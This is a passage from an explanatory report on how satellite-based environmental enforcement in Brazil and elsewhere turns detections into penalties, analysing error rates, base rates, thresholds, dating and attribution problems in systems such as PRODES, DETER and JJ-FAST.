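# What satellite environmental enforcement teaches about automated detection that leads to penalties or force

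## How does a satellite image become a penalty?

Satellite environmental enforcement means using images and other measurements from orbit to find breaches of environmental law and act against the people responsible. Governments use it against illegal forest clearing, crop burning, oil spills, methane leaks and unlicensed fishing. Brazil has one of the longest records. Its National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has produced PRODES, a yearly map of cleared native vegetation, since 1988. Since 2004 it has also run DETER, an alert system that directs inspectors to new clearings. According to INPE's Cláudio Almeida in *Forest Guardians* (Pivetta, 2024), the federal government wanted satellite images in the 1970s for the opposite purpose, to confirm that farm projects with public incentives were clearing the forest.

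Turning a satellite image into a penalty takes several decisions, some made by software and some by people, and each can go wrong in a different way.

### One clearing, from image to appeal

*O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental* (Almeida, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), INPE's guide for people who use its maps to judge landholders, shows images from three years of a patch of forest in the eastern Amazon, at about 2.75° south and 51.59° west. In 2020 and 2021 the patch has the colour and texture of primary forest. In 2022 its colour, texture and outline have all changed, so PRODES maps it as a clearing from that year. It can then lead to a penalty in the same way as any other clearing on the map.

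Staff at INPE, Brazil's space research institute, first choose which image to use. For the yearly map of the Amazon forest, they now work mainly from European satellites, whose optical images have pixels 10 metres wide. They prefer dry-season images because cloud hides the ground for much of the rest of the year. For DETER, INPE's deforestation alert system, speed matters more than detail, so they use satellites that pass over any given spot every day or two but produce images with pixels roughly 60 metres wide.

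A PRODES analyst compares the current image with those of the two previous years and outlines the areas where vegetation has disappeared. A digital mask covers land that INPE mapped as cleared in earlier years, so it is not counted twice. Until 2022 people did all of this by eye, and INPE is now working on adding artificial intelligence.

Two neighbouring patches in the same images show how a clearing can be left off the map. One was visible as a clearing in 2021, but the analysts overlooked it. Map makers call a missed case like this an omission error. INPE added the patch in 2022 as "residue", and Almeida and colleagues advise against using residue to judge a landholder, because its date is uncertain. The other patch was also visible in 2021, but it was smaller than 6.25 hectares, the minimum for the main Amazon map, so it appeared there only after it had grown. Nobody made a mistake with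 the second patch, but the effect on enforcement was much the same.

A false positive is a detection of something that did not happen, which map makers call a commission error. For example, an analyst might mistake a cloud shadow for bare ground. Definitions vary in borderline cases. *Configuration Assessment of Deter-RT* (Reis, Doblas and colleagues, 2025) counts an alert over standing forest as a false positive but puts trees felled by a storm in a separate class. That distinction makes sense for testing a sensor, but to a landholder, a fine based on either kind of alert would be a mistake.

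**The alert.** When Pivetta described DETER in 2024, ten technicians in Belém outlined new changes of 3 hectares or more every day and sorted them into types such as clear-cutting, mining, logging and fire scars. They distinguished human from natural damage partly by shape, since people tend to clear in straight lines. The alert gives the date of the image, but the day the trees fell remains unknown.

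Software is taking over some of this work. According to Reis and colleagues, every DETER system in operation in August 2025 still relied on people to read optical images. A month later, the government launched a version for the Amazon's grasslands and savannas that uses artificial intelligence to detect changes, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil has new system for daily monitoring of Amazon* (2025). INPE also ran a fully automatic radar system from 2021 to 2024 and is developing its successor, Deter-RT. Deter-RT applies two thresholds to the radar echo. One picks out the shadows that the remaining trees cast over newly open ground, and the other marks how far the weakened echo extends. When Reis and colleagues raised a factor that adjusts these thresholds, false positives fell and missed cases rose. Someone has to choose the balance between these errors before any particular landholder's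 case comes up.

The thresholds also vary with the distance to older clearings, an idea that Deter-RT takes over from the earlier radar system. Isolated clearings deep inside intact forest are rare in the Brazilian Amazon, so a weak signal there is more likely to be noise. This is a correction for the base rate, which means how common the event is among everything the system examines. The base rate strongly affects precision, the share of detections that are correct:

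precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of real events detected, and f is the share of non-events wrongly flagged. Suppose that a program examines a million plots, detects 95% of real clearings and wrongly flags 1% of intact plots. If 100,000 plots have lost their forest, it issues 95,000 correct alerts and 9,000 false ones, for a precision of 91%. If only 1,000 have, it issues 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, and precision is below 9%. Precision differs this much even though the detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases, so a single accuracy figure, such as those that officials quote for PRODES, is not enough to work out how many penalties would be based on errors.

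Someone may then confirm the alert. A ground check is an inspection of the site on land, at sea or from an aircraft. A cheaper option is to check more satellite images. MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping network, compares images from before and after the event, with pixels of 3.7 metres. Human review differs from both checks because the reviewer examines the case and can stop the penalty before it takes effect. The DETER technician who outlines a clearing does not do this kind of review, because the technician has no case file and no say over the penalty.

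**Attribution** links the event to the person, property, company or ship that authorities hold responsible. In Brazil, an official or a program overlays the outline of the clearing on the rural environmental registry (CAR), where landholders largely declare their own boundaries. A clearing that crosses the line by a few metres may belong to the neighbour, so Almeida and colleagues recommend testing any overlap against a 60-metre-wide strip inside the declared boundary.

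Some clearing is lawful, but PRODES does not show which. IBAMA, the federal environmental agency, looks for a permit in a national database and some state databases. Lawful clearing would look like an offence if its valid permit were missing from all of them.

**The penalty.** If IBAMA finds no permit, it can issue an embargo, an order that bars economic use of the cleared land. The steps do not always come in the order given here, because IBAMA also embargoes many clearings at once, by public notice, before it has established who cleared each one. It defends this practice in a technical note that Franco, as acting environment minister, forwarded to the Senate (*Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA*, 2026). IBAMA argues that an embargo is a precaution attached to the land, and that punishment, such as a fine, comes later and is decided person by person. The distinction matters legally, but it gives ranchers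 little relief in the meantime. One such notice in the state of Pará in May 2025 gave landholders 30 days to remove their cattle, as Nascimento (2025) reported for the state's news agency.

A landholder can contest an embargo only after IBAMA has imposed it, for instance by producing a permit or by showing that somebody else cleared the land or that the embargo covers too much of it. Where to complain depends on the error. INPE removes an outline from PRODES only if it does not match that year's satellite image, so a permit or later regrowth makes no difference. A landholder with a valid permit therefore has to take it to IBAMA, or to the bank that refused the loan.

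### What the sensors measure, and what they miss

*Forest clearing.* Optical sensors measure reflected sunlight, so they can't image the ground at night or through cloud or smoke. Reis and colleagues describe cloud over the Amazon as a pervasive problem from November to April. Radar works through cloud and at night, but its images are harder to interpret.

Thermal sensors detect crop fires by measuring the heat they give off, by day or night. The most widely used sensors have pixels from a few hundred metres to a kilometre across and pass over a field only a few times a day. They miss small fires that burn out between passes, and cloud or thick smoke can hide larger ones.

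*Oil slicks.* Oil smooths the small ripples that send a radar pulse back to the satellite, so a slick appears as a dark patch in the radar image. Radar works at night and through cloud, but detecting a slick requires moderate wind, because calm water looks dark everywhere and strong wind breaks the slick up. Films of algae can also look much like oil.

Satellites detect methane plumes with spectrometers. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, and a spectrometer measures how much of that light is missing from sunlight reflected off the ground. The method needs daylight and a clear sky, and it works poorly over dark surfaces such as water. Instruments that cover the whole globe detect only very large leaks, while those that can find smaller ones have to point at a chosen site.

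Many fishing vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position to satellites. The crew can switch the transponder off or enter false details. Satellite radar can still detect the hull, and satellite cameras can detect the lamps at night. However, both often miss small wooden boats, and days may pass between radar images.

Of these signals, only the transponder's contains a name, and the ship's crew supplies it. Investigators using any other sensor need a separate source to identify the ship.

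### From a warning letter to physical force

The sanctions that can follow differ in how much they hurt and in how far anyone can undo them after a mistake.

| Action | Immediate effect | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Tells the recipient to stop or explain | Nearly everything |
| Loan refusal | Cuts off credit for the farm | The bank can lend later, but a lost planting season stays lost |
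| Embargo | Bars use of the cleared land and puts off lenders and buyers | The agency can lift it, but not restore the lost income |
| Fine | Takes money | The state can refund it |
| Seizure | Takes cattle, timber or machines | The state can return them, if they have kept their value |
| Destruction of equipment | Burns or disables machines | Only compensation remains |
| Force against people | Boarding, arrest, use of weapons | An arrest can end in release; nobody can reverse a death |

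A fine sounds harsher than an embargo, but it is easier to reverse. In Brazil it may also hurt offenders less than an embargo, which takes effect at once. Wallace Lopes, who represents federal environmental agents, says in Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026) that offenders usually pay less than 5% of the value of their fines, because appeals outlast the time limits.

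Brazilian law covers most of this range. IBAMA's *Controle do desmatamento na Amazônia* (2025) lists penalties from a warning through fines and seizure to the demolition of buildings. The law limits an embargo to the illegally cleared land and exempts subsistence farming, although the loss of credit can extend well beyond that land. Agents who raid illegal mines in the forest often burn dredges and excavators on the spot because they cannot easily haul them out, and the owner can contest this only afterwards. The list of environmental penalties does not include force against people, which occurs through policing and the boarding of ships at sea.

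### Three ways to connect an alert to a sanction

DETER began with the simplest arrangement, in which **the agency sends an inspector in response to an alert**. Climate Policy Initiative's *Brazil Knows What to Do to Fight Deforestation in the Amazon*, a 2019 policy brief, describes how officers had depended on tip-offs and short-range helicopter flights, and often arrived after the machines had gone. Alerts let them arrive while the clearing was still under way, when they could seize or destroy equipment. The officers punish only if they find evidence at the site, so a false positive wastes a journey but does the landholder no harm, provided that the officers inspect the site properly.

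In the second arrangement, **an official issues the penalty from a desk**, mainly because travel is slow. IBAMA has used satellite images to issue embargoes remotely since 2016. The agency told Mongabay that an agent issues about two embargoes a day in the field and up to ten at a computer. Agencies also issue fines this way. Paraná's state environmental agency, Instituto Água e Terra, issued 218 penalty notices in eight days by matching satellite images to the CAR, without sending anyone to the field. A guide by MapBiomas (2023) collects Brazilian court decisions that accept such images as proof without a site visit.

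An official still signs, but how much that official checks can vary a great deal. The remote embargo rule of Inea (2025), Rio de Janeiro state's environmental agency, defines the technical report as a document that software generates automatically. If the official misses a false positive, the farm stays restricted until an appeal succeeds. Mongabay's *Brazil Congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026) reported in May that Congress, responding to this concern, had passed a bill against remote embargoes.

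In the third arrangement, **the record itself triggers a block**, with no official deciding the individual case. Brazil's new farm-credit rule comes close. The environment ministry computes which properties in the CAR overlap with PRODES clearings from after July 2019, and banks must check the resulting list before they lend. Under Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026), this duty starts in January 2027 for the largest properties and reaches the smallest in January 2028. The ministry warns in its *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia* (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima) that an overlap creates no presumption of illegality. Even so, a landholder on the list can't get a loan for the property without a clearing permit, a plan to restore or regularise the land, or a technical report showing that no clearing took place after the cut-off date (Bronoski, 2026, *Adiamento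 de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT*).

The credit rule thus blocks credit before anyone has to check legality, and it leaves the landholder to start that check. Bank staff handle the paperwork, but no one has to review the case before the property goes on the list. Brazilian legislators are considering a limit on this kind of automation. According to Senado Federal's *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026), a Senate committee approved a bill on 4 November 2026 that would require human supervision of decisions with legal effects when artificial intelligence is used in environmental protection.

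## How often are satellite detections wrong?

In March 2026 INPE replied to critics who claim that PRODES makes many mistakes. Its reply, *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes*, relies on overall accuracy, which is the share of all sampled points, cleared or not, that the map classifies correctly.

| Map | Who checked it | Sample | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon forest, 2022 | Federal University of Goiás | 1,495 points | 98.8% |
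| Non-forest vegetation in the Amazon, to 2022 | Federal University of Goiás | 2,100 points | 96% |
| Cerrado, the savanna of central Brazil, 2022 | Federal University of Goiás | 17 errors among 697 points in natural vegetation | 94.3% |
| Atlantic Forest, 2023 | National Institute of the Atlantic Forest | 2,084 points | 99%, or 88% with older clearings included |

For the Amazon forest map, staff at the Goiás laboratory picked points at random within separate groups, such as recently cleared land, forest near clearings and isolated forest. A simple random sample of 1,495 points would have contained only about four new clearings, too few to test how well the map detected them. For each point, the staff looked at several images a year from 2019 to 2022 and decided for themselves what had happened.

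The 98.8% figure applies to 108 of the 229 satellite scenes that cover the region, according to INPE's *A taxa consolidada de desmatamento para os nove estados da Amazônia Legal* (2023). INPE prioritizes these scenes because clearing is concentrated there, and they contained 96% of the area cleared that year. If the error rates were the same in the other scenes, false positives would make up a larger share of detections there because clearing is much rarer.

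The Goiás staff also worked from Landsat images, the main type that INPE's analysts had used to draw the 2022 map. They could catch cases where an analyst had misread an image, but they would probably repeat any mistake caused by the image itself. INPE also sends people to check sites on the ground, as it did in the Amazon in 2023 and the Pantanal wetlands in 2025. It describes its validators as external and independent, though the validator for the Pampa grasslands was IBAMA, which issues embargoes.

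INPE doesn't fully explain some of its figures. Seventeen errors in 697 points would mean an accuracy of 97.6%, so for the Cerrado INPE must have either counted other points too or weighted some points more heavily. INPE also concludes that accuracy was above 94% in every case, although the figure for the Atlantic Forest was 88%. It explains that older clearings are harder to interpret.

Dates may be unreliable elsewhere too. *Unaccounted for nonforest vegetation loss in the Brazilian Amazon* (Messias, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports that 99% of the land the non-forest map labels as natural vegetation is natural, and that the map correctly labels 99% of natural vegetation. The map's overall accuracy is only 96%, so many of the remaining errors are probably within the cleared land, for instance where the map assigns a clearing to the wrong period. Brazil's farm-credit rule applies to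 clearing after July 2019, so a wrong date could block a loan even if the clearing is real.

### Why 98.8% accuracy says little about wrongful flags

New clearings are so rare that a map of the Amazon forest showing none in the year to July 2022 would have been more than 99.7% accurate by area. People cleared 11,594 square kilometres that year. INPE reports that cloud hid 110,519 square kilometres, or 2.7% of the forest area, which implies a total of about 4.1 million square kilometres. The base rate of clearing was therefore a little under 0.3%.

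Suppose a program examines 1,000,000 plots, 3,000 of which have lost their forest, and finds 90% of those. The table compares two false positive rates (the share of intact plots that the program wrongly flags).

| | 0.5% of intact plots flagged | 0.05% of intact plots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| False flags | 4,985 | about 499 |
| Missed cases | 300 | 300 |
| Precision | 35% | 84% |
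| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 99.9% |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from PRODES. They show how a program can be right about 99.5% of plots even though almost two thirds of the plots it flags are intact. If each plot had a different owner and every flag led to a penalty, 4,985 people would be penalized for clearings that never happened. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would prevent about 4,500 of those penalties but would raise overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

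Precision also falls when fewer people break the law. INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025) estimates that clearing in the year to July 2025 was half the 2022 level. If the number of cleared plots also fell by half, from 3,000 to 1,500, the same program would have a precision of 21% at the higher false positive rate and 73% at the lower one. So if enforcement reduces clearing, a larger share of flags will be false even though the program hasn't changed.

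The precision of PRODES is hard to infer from the 98.8% because INPE's note doesn't break the result down by class. If every sampled point counted equally, about 18 of the 1,495 were wrong, and the precision for new clearings depends on how many of those 18 were on land that the map showed as newly cleared. If the Goiás staff weighted the points by area, which is common with this kind of sample, standing forest dominates the result and mistakes about new clearings barely affect it.

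### The error table for Mato Grosso

Adami, Gomes and colleagues (2017), in *A confiabilidade do PRODES*, give a breakdown for an earlier map, the 2014 PRODES map of Mato Grosso, a large farming state partly in the Amazon. They describe this as the first estimate of how accurate PRODES is, almost thirty years after the programme began.

The team drew 251 points from land mapped as newly cleared and 251 from the remaining forest, most of the latter near older clearings. Three evaluators judged each point using the images used for PRODES, sharper images from another satellite and a record of how green the spot had been over time. The team accepted the most common verdict. It dropped 30 points, mainly because of cloud, poor images or disagreement between evaluators, which left 472. Points near the edge of a clearing were especially hard to judge.

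| | Evaluators saw forest | Evaluators saw a clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Map showed forest | 248 | 0 |
| Map showed a new clearing | 26 | 198 |

Of the 224 points that the map showed as newly cleared, 198 were correct, a precision of 88.4%. About one in nine was still forest. Most map makers call this measure of precision "user's accuracy", but Adami and colleagues label it "producer's accuracy".

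Overall accuracy was as low as 94.5% only because the sample had almost as many clearings as forest points. If new clearings had made up 0.3% of the sample and the map had made mistakes at the same rates, overall accuracy would have been 99.97%, but precision would still have been 88.4%.

About 70% of the 26 wrong points lay within three pixels of the edge of an outline, or 90 metres in a Landsat image. In most of those cases, the analyst had probably found a real clearing and drawn it slightly too large. Only about eight points, less than 4% of those mapped as newly cleared, lay deeper inside. The errors therefore don't mean that one landholder in nine was wrongly accused, although an outline that is too large can still cause trouble if it extends onto a neighbour's land. The 60-metre tolerance that Almeida and colleagues recommend is two Landsat pixels wide, so it would allow for many of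 these errors but not all.

The table shows no missed cases among 248 forest points, but the true rate could still be about 1%. Across the Amazon, 1% of the forest is more than three times the area cleared in 2022, so the sample does not rule out a large area of missed clearing.

All of this concerns one state in one year. INPE has used sharper images for the Amazon forest map since 2024, which should make the edges more accurate, but measuring any improvement would require a new error table.

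### How much of the accuracy is human

After analysts draw a PRODES map, a senior auditor reviews all of it and corrects any errors before INPE publishes it. Messias and colleagues describe how a separate team of auditors checked every outline on the non-forest map for false positives, missed cases and faulty geometry, using high-resolution images where necessary.

The outside validators sample the map after these corrections, so the 98.8% measures the combined work of the satellite, the analyst and the auditor. INPE's note does not say how many corrections the auditor made. The 98.8% also does not show how accurate a program would be if it drew the outlines and nobody checked them, which matters because INPE is now working to automate parts of the mapping.

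The auditor, like the DETER technicians, has no say over penalties. INPE also cites the small number of requests to correct PRODES as evidence of accuracy, but that number depends on who knows about the procedure as well as on the map's accuracy.

### Automatic forest alerts and the choice of threshold

Automatic systems that have to deliver results quickly can be much less precise. One is JJ-FAST, which Japan's space agency (JAXA) and development agency (JICA) have run since 2016. It searches tropical forests using radar satellite images with a resolution of 50 metres, normally taken every 42 days. *ALOS-2 Robust Operational Deforestation Detection and Early Warning in Amazonia with JJ-FAST*, a conference abstract by the system's developers, reports that IBAMA recently began using JJ-FAST detections as core information in operations against illegal clearing.

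The developers tested the system on three sites in Brazil, each one degree of latitude by one of longitude, by looking for clearings in daily high-resolution images. With settings that favoured precision, the system's precision was 70.2% for detections larger than 1.5 hectares, but it found only 28.2% of the clearings. With settings that favoured finding more clearings, it found 38.7%, and precision fell to 40.7%.

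Treating these percentages as simple counts makes the exchange easier to see. Suppose that an area has 1,000 real clearings.

| | Strict settings | Loose settings |
|---|---|---|
| Clearings found | 282 | 387 |
| Clearings missed | 718 | 613 |
| False alerts | about 120 | about 564 |

The loose settings find 105 more clearings but also produce about 444 more false alerts, more than four for each extra clearing. Neither setting is good at both finding clearings and avoiding false alerts, because some undisturbed forest gives a radar signal much like that of a real clearing. Moving the threshold only changes which of these ambiguous places the system reports. To reduce both missed clearings and false alerts, the developers would need a better signal, for example from sharper images, more frequent passes or a second sensor.

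The developers call the performance outstanding, and the task is indeed difficult. They also argue that their test probably understates the accuracy, because the optical images they used for comparison were often poor and some real clearings may have been hard to see.

JJ-FAST is most useful in the rainy season, when cloud blocks optical satellites, but the test sites provided no evidence about that season. The developers therefore checked every detection in the Brazilian Amazon from the 2023–24 rainy season and adjusted the settings. After the adjustment, 48.7% of detections above 1.5 hectares were correct, compared with 78.9% of those above 10 hectares. An agency could raise its accuracy by acting only on large detections, but the system would then do little to deter people who clear small patches.

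The right threshold depends on what happens after the alert. Suppose that a wrongful penalty is *w* times as bad as letting a real offence go, and that *p* is the probability that the alert is correct. Acting on the alert makes sense only if

p > w / (1 + w)

If a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad as a missed offence, the probability of an offence has to exceed 90% before the agency imposes one. If the agency only sends an inspector, a mistake wastes a trip. If that is a quarter as bad as a missed offence, a probability above 20% is enough. A list of alerts with a precision of 41% could therefore be accurate enough to guide patrols but not nearly accurate enough for automatic fines. An agency can run into trouble if it takes a system tuned for patrols and later attaches penalties to its output without raising the threshold.

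INPE had to make a similar choice for Deter-RT, its automatic radar system. Reis and colleagues compared nine configurations in 26 test areas. To estimate false positives, they checked 2,547 alerts that barely overlapped with PRODES, the ones most likely to be wrong, against monthly high-resolution images. They preferred the middle of three values for the factor that adjusts the detection thresholds. Their scores also depend on the rule that a clearing counted as found only if the alerts covered at least half of it. An alert that correctly pointed inspectors to one corner of a large clearing would have counted as a miss.

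Waiting for more images can help when changing the detection threshold alone cannot. RADD, another radar system for tropical forests, updates the probability of a clearing as each new image arrives and confirms an alert only when that probability is high. *Forest disturbance alerts for the Congo Basin using Sentinel-1* (Reiche et al., 2021) reports a precision of 97.6% and finds that RADD detected 95% of disturbances of at least 0.2 hectares. Those figures come from a different forest and different sensors than JJ-FAST's, so they do not show that RADD would perform better in the same place. A second or third image can still remove many false positives, but the agency has to wait for it while any real clearing continues.

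### Dry forests, and what a second look removes

Most of these systems were designed for dense, wet forest and can fail elsewhere. GLAD, an automatic system from the University of Maryland, detects lost tree cover in Landsat images across the tropics. MapBiomas first used it as its main source of alerts for much of Brazil. But GLAD works more reliably where trees cover at least 60% of the ground, so it missed clearings in more open vegetation. MapBiomas then supported systems designed for each region. One of these produced 2,126 alerts in four river basins of the Atlantic Forest, in addition to GLAD's.

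The Caatinga, a dry thorn forest in Brazil's north-east, has the opposite problem as well. Most of its trees drop their leaves in the dry season, so a healthy forest can look cleared from above. Costa, Lentini and colleagues, in *All Deforestation Matters* (2024), describe how they changed a standard measure to deal with this. The measure starts by estimating how much of each pixel is green vegetation (G), bare branches and other dry plant material (N) and soil (S). The standard version is

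(G − N − S) / (G + N + S)

and their adjusted version is

(G − S) / (G + N + S)

Consider a leafless but intact forest that is 20% green, 60% branches and 20% soil. The standard measure gives −0.6. A cleared field with 10% green, 10% dry plant material and 80% soil scores −0.8, which is not very different. With the adjusted measure the forest scores 0 and the field −0.7, so the two are much easier to tell apart. (These proportions are invented for the example.)

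Costa and colleagues compared each month's image with a reference built from the previous three years. They tried several thresholds in different watersheds and chose the one that best limited both false positives and missed cases in the dry and rainy seasons. They still list seasonality and cloud cover among the system's problems.

MapBiomas reviews alerts from this and other systems. Its software first removes alerts for clearings that MapBiomas has already published. Trained analysts then inspect high-resolution images, discard false positives and record the reason, such as harvested crops, planted trees or seasonal change. A program redraws the outlines of the remaining alerts, and a supervisor checks the result. MapBiomas usually publishes an alert 30 to 90 days after the original detection. It recommends using the original systems to catch people in the act.

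*Avaliação da acurácia do sistema de monitoramento do desmatamento PRODES-Cerrado* (Machado, 2023) gives an idea of how many detections this second look can remove. In this undergraduate thesis, Machado, a former MapBiomas intern, examined a sample of 943 PRODES outlines from 2020 and 2021 that MapBiomas had checked in the central state of Goiás. Analysts confirmed 761 of them, or 80.7%, which looks much worse than the 94.3% that INPE reports for the Cerrado.

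Of the 182 outlines that analysts rejected, 127 were duplicates, often because two outlines were close together in place and time. Without the duplicates, analysts confirmed 761 of 816 outlines, or 93%. They rejected another 22 because of seasonal change and 10 because of farming, where the map showed dry vegetation or work on existing fields as new clearing. Together, these 32 errors made up 3.4% of the full sample of 943. Some of the other rejected areas had been cleared earlier.

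Duplicate outlines of one clearing are harmless on a map if someone merges them, but a program that treats each outline as a separate offence could issue two penalties. Seasonal change mistaken for clearing is worse for the landholder, because no clearing happened.

MapBiomas analysts review only places that another system has already flagged, so their review cannot recover cases those systems missed. To miss fewer cases, MapBiomas draws on several systems and adds yearly maps such as PRODES. The analysts can also make mistakes, and MapBiomas corrects or cancels published alerts when agencies or users show that the alerts are wrong.

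### Methane leaks

Researchers can test methane satellites more directly by releasing a measured amount of gas as a satellite passes overhead and asking the teams that analyse the images to estimate how much was released. In a single-blind test, the analysts know where and when to look, but not whether any gas was released or how much.

In *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* (2023), Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues report what they describe as the first single-blind test of methane detection by satellite, carried out in a US desert. Five teams correctly identified 71% of the emissions. GHGSat, a commercial system that points at chosen sites, detected a release of 0.2 tonnes per hour, while the smallest release detected with Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8, which cover much wider areas, was 1.4 tonnes per hour. About three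 quarters of the estimates of leak size were within 50% of the true value. That may be accurate enough to send a repair crew, but it is a wide margin for a fine based on the amount of gas.

*Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin et al., 2024) describes a larger test, with 82 releases over two months. Six teams analysed the images. They correctly detected methane 46 times and missed it 41 times. In all 34 cases where there was no methane to detect, they correctly reported none.

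The absence of false positives in 34 cases is encouraging, but even if all the cases were independent, the result would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 8%. An operator that searches thousands of sites, most of them without a large leak, needs a much lower rate. The desert was also an easy background, and the teams knew exactly where any gas would come from. In ordinary use, analysts have to find the source themselves among buildings, roads and changes in soil that can produce a similar signal.

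A satellite can miss a leak below its detection limit, so a regulator should not treat an image that shows no leak as proof of compliance.

### Ships on radar

Researchers test detection systems on ships that broadcast their position, since they know roughly where each one should appear in the radar image. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues used this approach in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), a study of radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites. Their system detected more than 95% of vessels longer than 50 metres and roughly 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. The detection rate fell steeply for smaller boats.

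This method measures missed cases well, at least for the kinds of ships that carry transponders, but it is much less useful for measuring false positives. Rocks, oil platforms, wind turbines and sea ice can produce bright spots, and a strong reflection from one object can create a ghost image elsewhere. Researchers can remove many of these false positives by excluding icy waters and objects that stay in the same place for months.

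Satellite detections are least certain for the ships that enforcement agencies most want to find. If a bright spot in a satellite image matches a position broadcast by a ship, the agency can be fairly confident that the spot is a ship, but it also has little reason to suspect that ship of hiding. A spot without a match could be a vessel with its transponder off, a boat too small to need one, or no vessel at all. The agency would need a sharper image, an aircraft or a patrol to find out which, and by then any vessel there may have moved.

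## When a detected change is real, is it illegal, and who is responsible?

A satellite detection can be correct and still support a wrong accusation. Suppose a rancher in the Amazon gets a permit to clear 30 hectares of forest and stays within the permitted area. PRODES shows the clearing in the right place and the right year, but on the map it looks the same as an illegal clearing next door.

PRODES is designed to work this way. In the guide that INPE produced after discussions with federal prosecutors, Almeida and colleagues describe PRODES as a map of vegetation loss at a given moment. An outline therefore stays on the map even if the clearing had a permit or the vegetation later grew back, including when the owner restored the land as the law requires. This makes sense for measuring how much native vegetation Brazil has lost, but a register of offences would need updating whenever a permit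 was found or an owner restored the land.

MapBiomas follows a similar policy. It adds a permit to its report on a clearing if it finds one in the federal database or a user supplies one, but it cancels an alert only if no native vegetation was lost. It also publishes losses caused by landslides and floods and advises banks not to refuse credit because of them.

These distinctions are easy to overlook once a detection appears on an official list. Brazil's Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima warns against presuming illegality from an overlap, but AP's *Brazilian banks to verify satellite deforestation data for rural credit* described the ministry's list as a registry of areas with potential illegal deforestation.

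How likely a detected clearing is to be illegal also depends on the region. Brazil's Forest Code generally lets landholders clear up to 20% of a forested property in the Amazon, but up to 80% in most of the rest of the country, if they have a permit and leave protected areas such as riverbanks alone. A correctly mapped clearing in the savanna is therefore more likely than one in the Amazon to be something the owner could have got a permit for.

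Whether clearing is legal sometimes depends on the type and date of a document. Under Banco Central do Brasil's May 2026 resolution on farm credit, banks can accept a state "authorization for alternative land use" only if the state issued it before 15 March 2026. After that date, the landholder needs a vegetation suppression authorization that meets new national standards. Two farmers with state approval to clear identical plots could therefore get different answers from the bank.

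Checking for permits before flagging anyone could reduce these mistakes. Nassar (2026), in *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização*, proposes that government agencies identify each clearing, look for an authorisation and publish the result for banks and buyers. Nassar heads the association of Brazil's soy processors, whose members would otherwise have to do some of this checking. The checks would be only as reliable as the permit records, which are incomplete.

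### When did the clearing happen?

Many environmental rules apply only to clearing after a certain date, and the dates differ. Almeida and colleagues list three:

| Rule | Clearing counts if it happened after | Smallest area that counts in the Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle agreements between meatpackers and prosecutors | 22 July 2008 | More than 6.25 hectares |
| Subsidised farm credit | 31 July 2019 | More than 6.25 hectares in total |
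| European Union rules on deforestation-free products | 31 December 2020 | 0.5 hectares |

A 20-hectare clearing from March 2020 would count under the first two rules but not the third. One from March 2019 would count only under the first. Misdating a clearing by a few months can therefore disqualify an eligible farm from a loan.

A PRODES outline shows only that the vegetation disappeared between last year's image and this year's. Suppose INPE compared images of a farm from 5 July 2019 and 10 July 2020, and the owner felled the forest on 20 July 2019. The clearing happened 11 days before the credit cut-off, but it would appear on the 2020 map with an image date of 10 July 2020.

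Almeida and colleagues recommend using the image date to check compliance. This is better than nothing, but the image date is only the latest date on which the clearing could have happened. A program that treats it as the date of the clearing will tend to date clearings too late, which disadvantages the landholder. To show that a clearing came after the cut-off, the program would also need an image taken on or after the cut-off that shows the vegetation still standing.

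The uncertainty is greater for residue, the clearings that analysts missed in earlier years. In the data, the code d2020 marks a clearing that INPE assigns to the 2020 mapping year, which runs from August 2019 to July 2020, while r2020 marks a clearing from an earlier mapping year that analysts added in 2020. A program that ignored the letter would put the r2020 clearing after the credit cut-off, when it almost certainly came before. An r2021 clearing could fall on either side of the cut-off.

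Small clearings that grow past the Amazon map's 6.25-hectare minimum can cause a similar problem. For example, a farmer might clear 5 hectares in June 2019 and another 2 in 2020. If an analyst outlines all 7 hectares as a 2020 clearing, the farm exceeds the credit limit, although the farmer cleared only 2 hectares after the cut-off.

Besides residue, Almeida and colleagues warn against using three other sets of outlines to check compliance or identify embargoes:

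| Layer | What it contains | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Small Amazon clearings | Forest clearings of 1 to 6.25 hectares, mapped since 2021 | They are below the size that INPE uses for its official rate and for compliance |
| Accumulated clearing | Everything cleared up to 2007 in the Amazon forest, or up to 2000 elsewhere | It gives no year for each clearing |
| EU cut-off map | Additional clearing visible by the end of 2020, from 0.5 hectares | Every outline has the date 31 December 2020 |

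INPE made the last of these only for exports to the European Union, but someone could easily misuse it because it looks like a more detailed version of PRODES. It covers 16,294.8 square kilometres, according to INPE's *O valor de incremento de desmatamento/supressão de vegetação nativa* (2025), about 40% more than was cleared in the Amazon in the year to July 2022. A bank that took the date literally would treat all of that land as cleared after July 2019, including land cleared many years earlier.

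INPE's record of complaints suggests that wrong dates cause more trouble than clearings that never happened. Up to 2024, users had asked INPE to review 683 of the roughly 6.5 million outlines in its database. INPE changed the date of 43% of them (about 294), removed 2.48% (17) and left 26% unchanged. It does not explain what happened to the rest. Landholders and companies chose which outlines to dispute, so these percentages don't apply to the whole map.

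### Whose land is it on?

A program connects a clearing to a farm by overlaying two maps that were not designed to fit together. INPE draws PRODES at a nominal scale of 1:75,000, so one millimetre on the map represents 75 metres on the ground. The farm boundaries in the CAR are self-declared and need no official survey.

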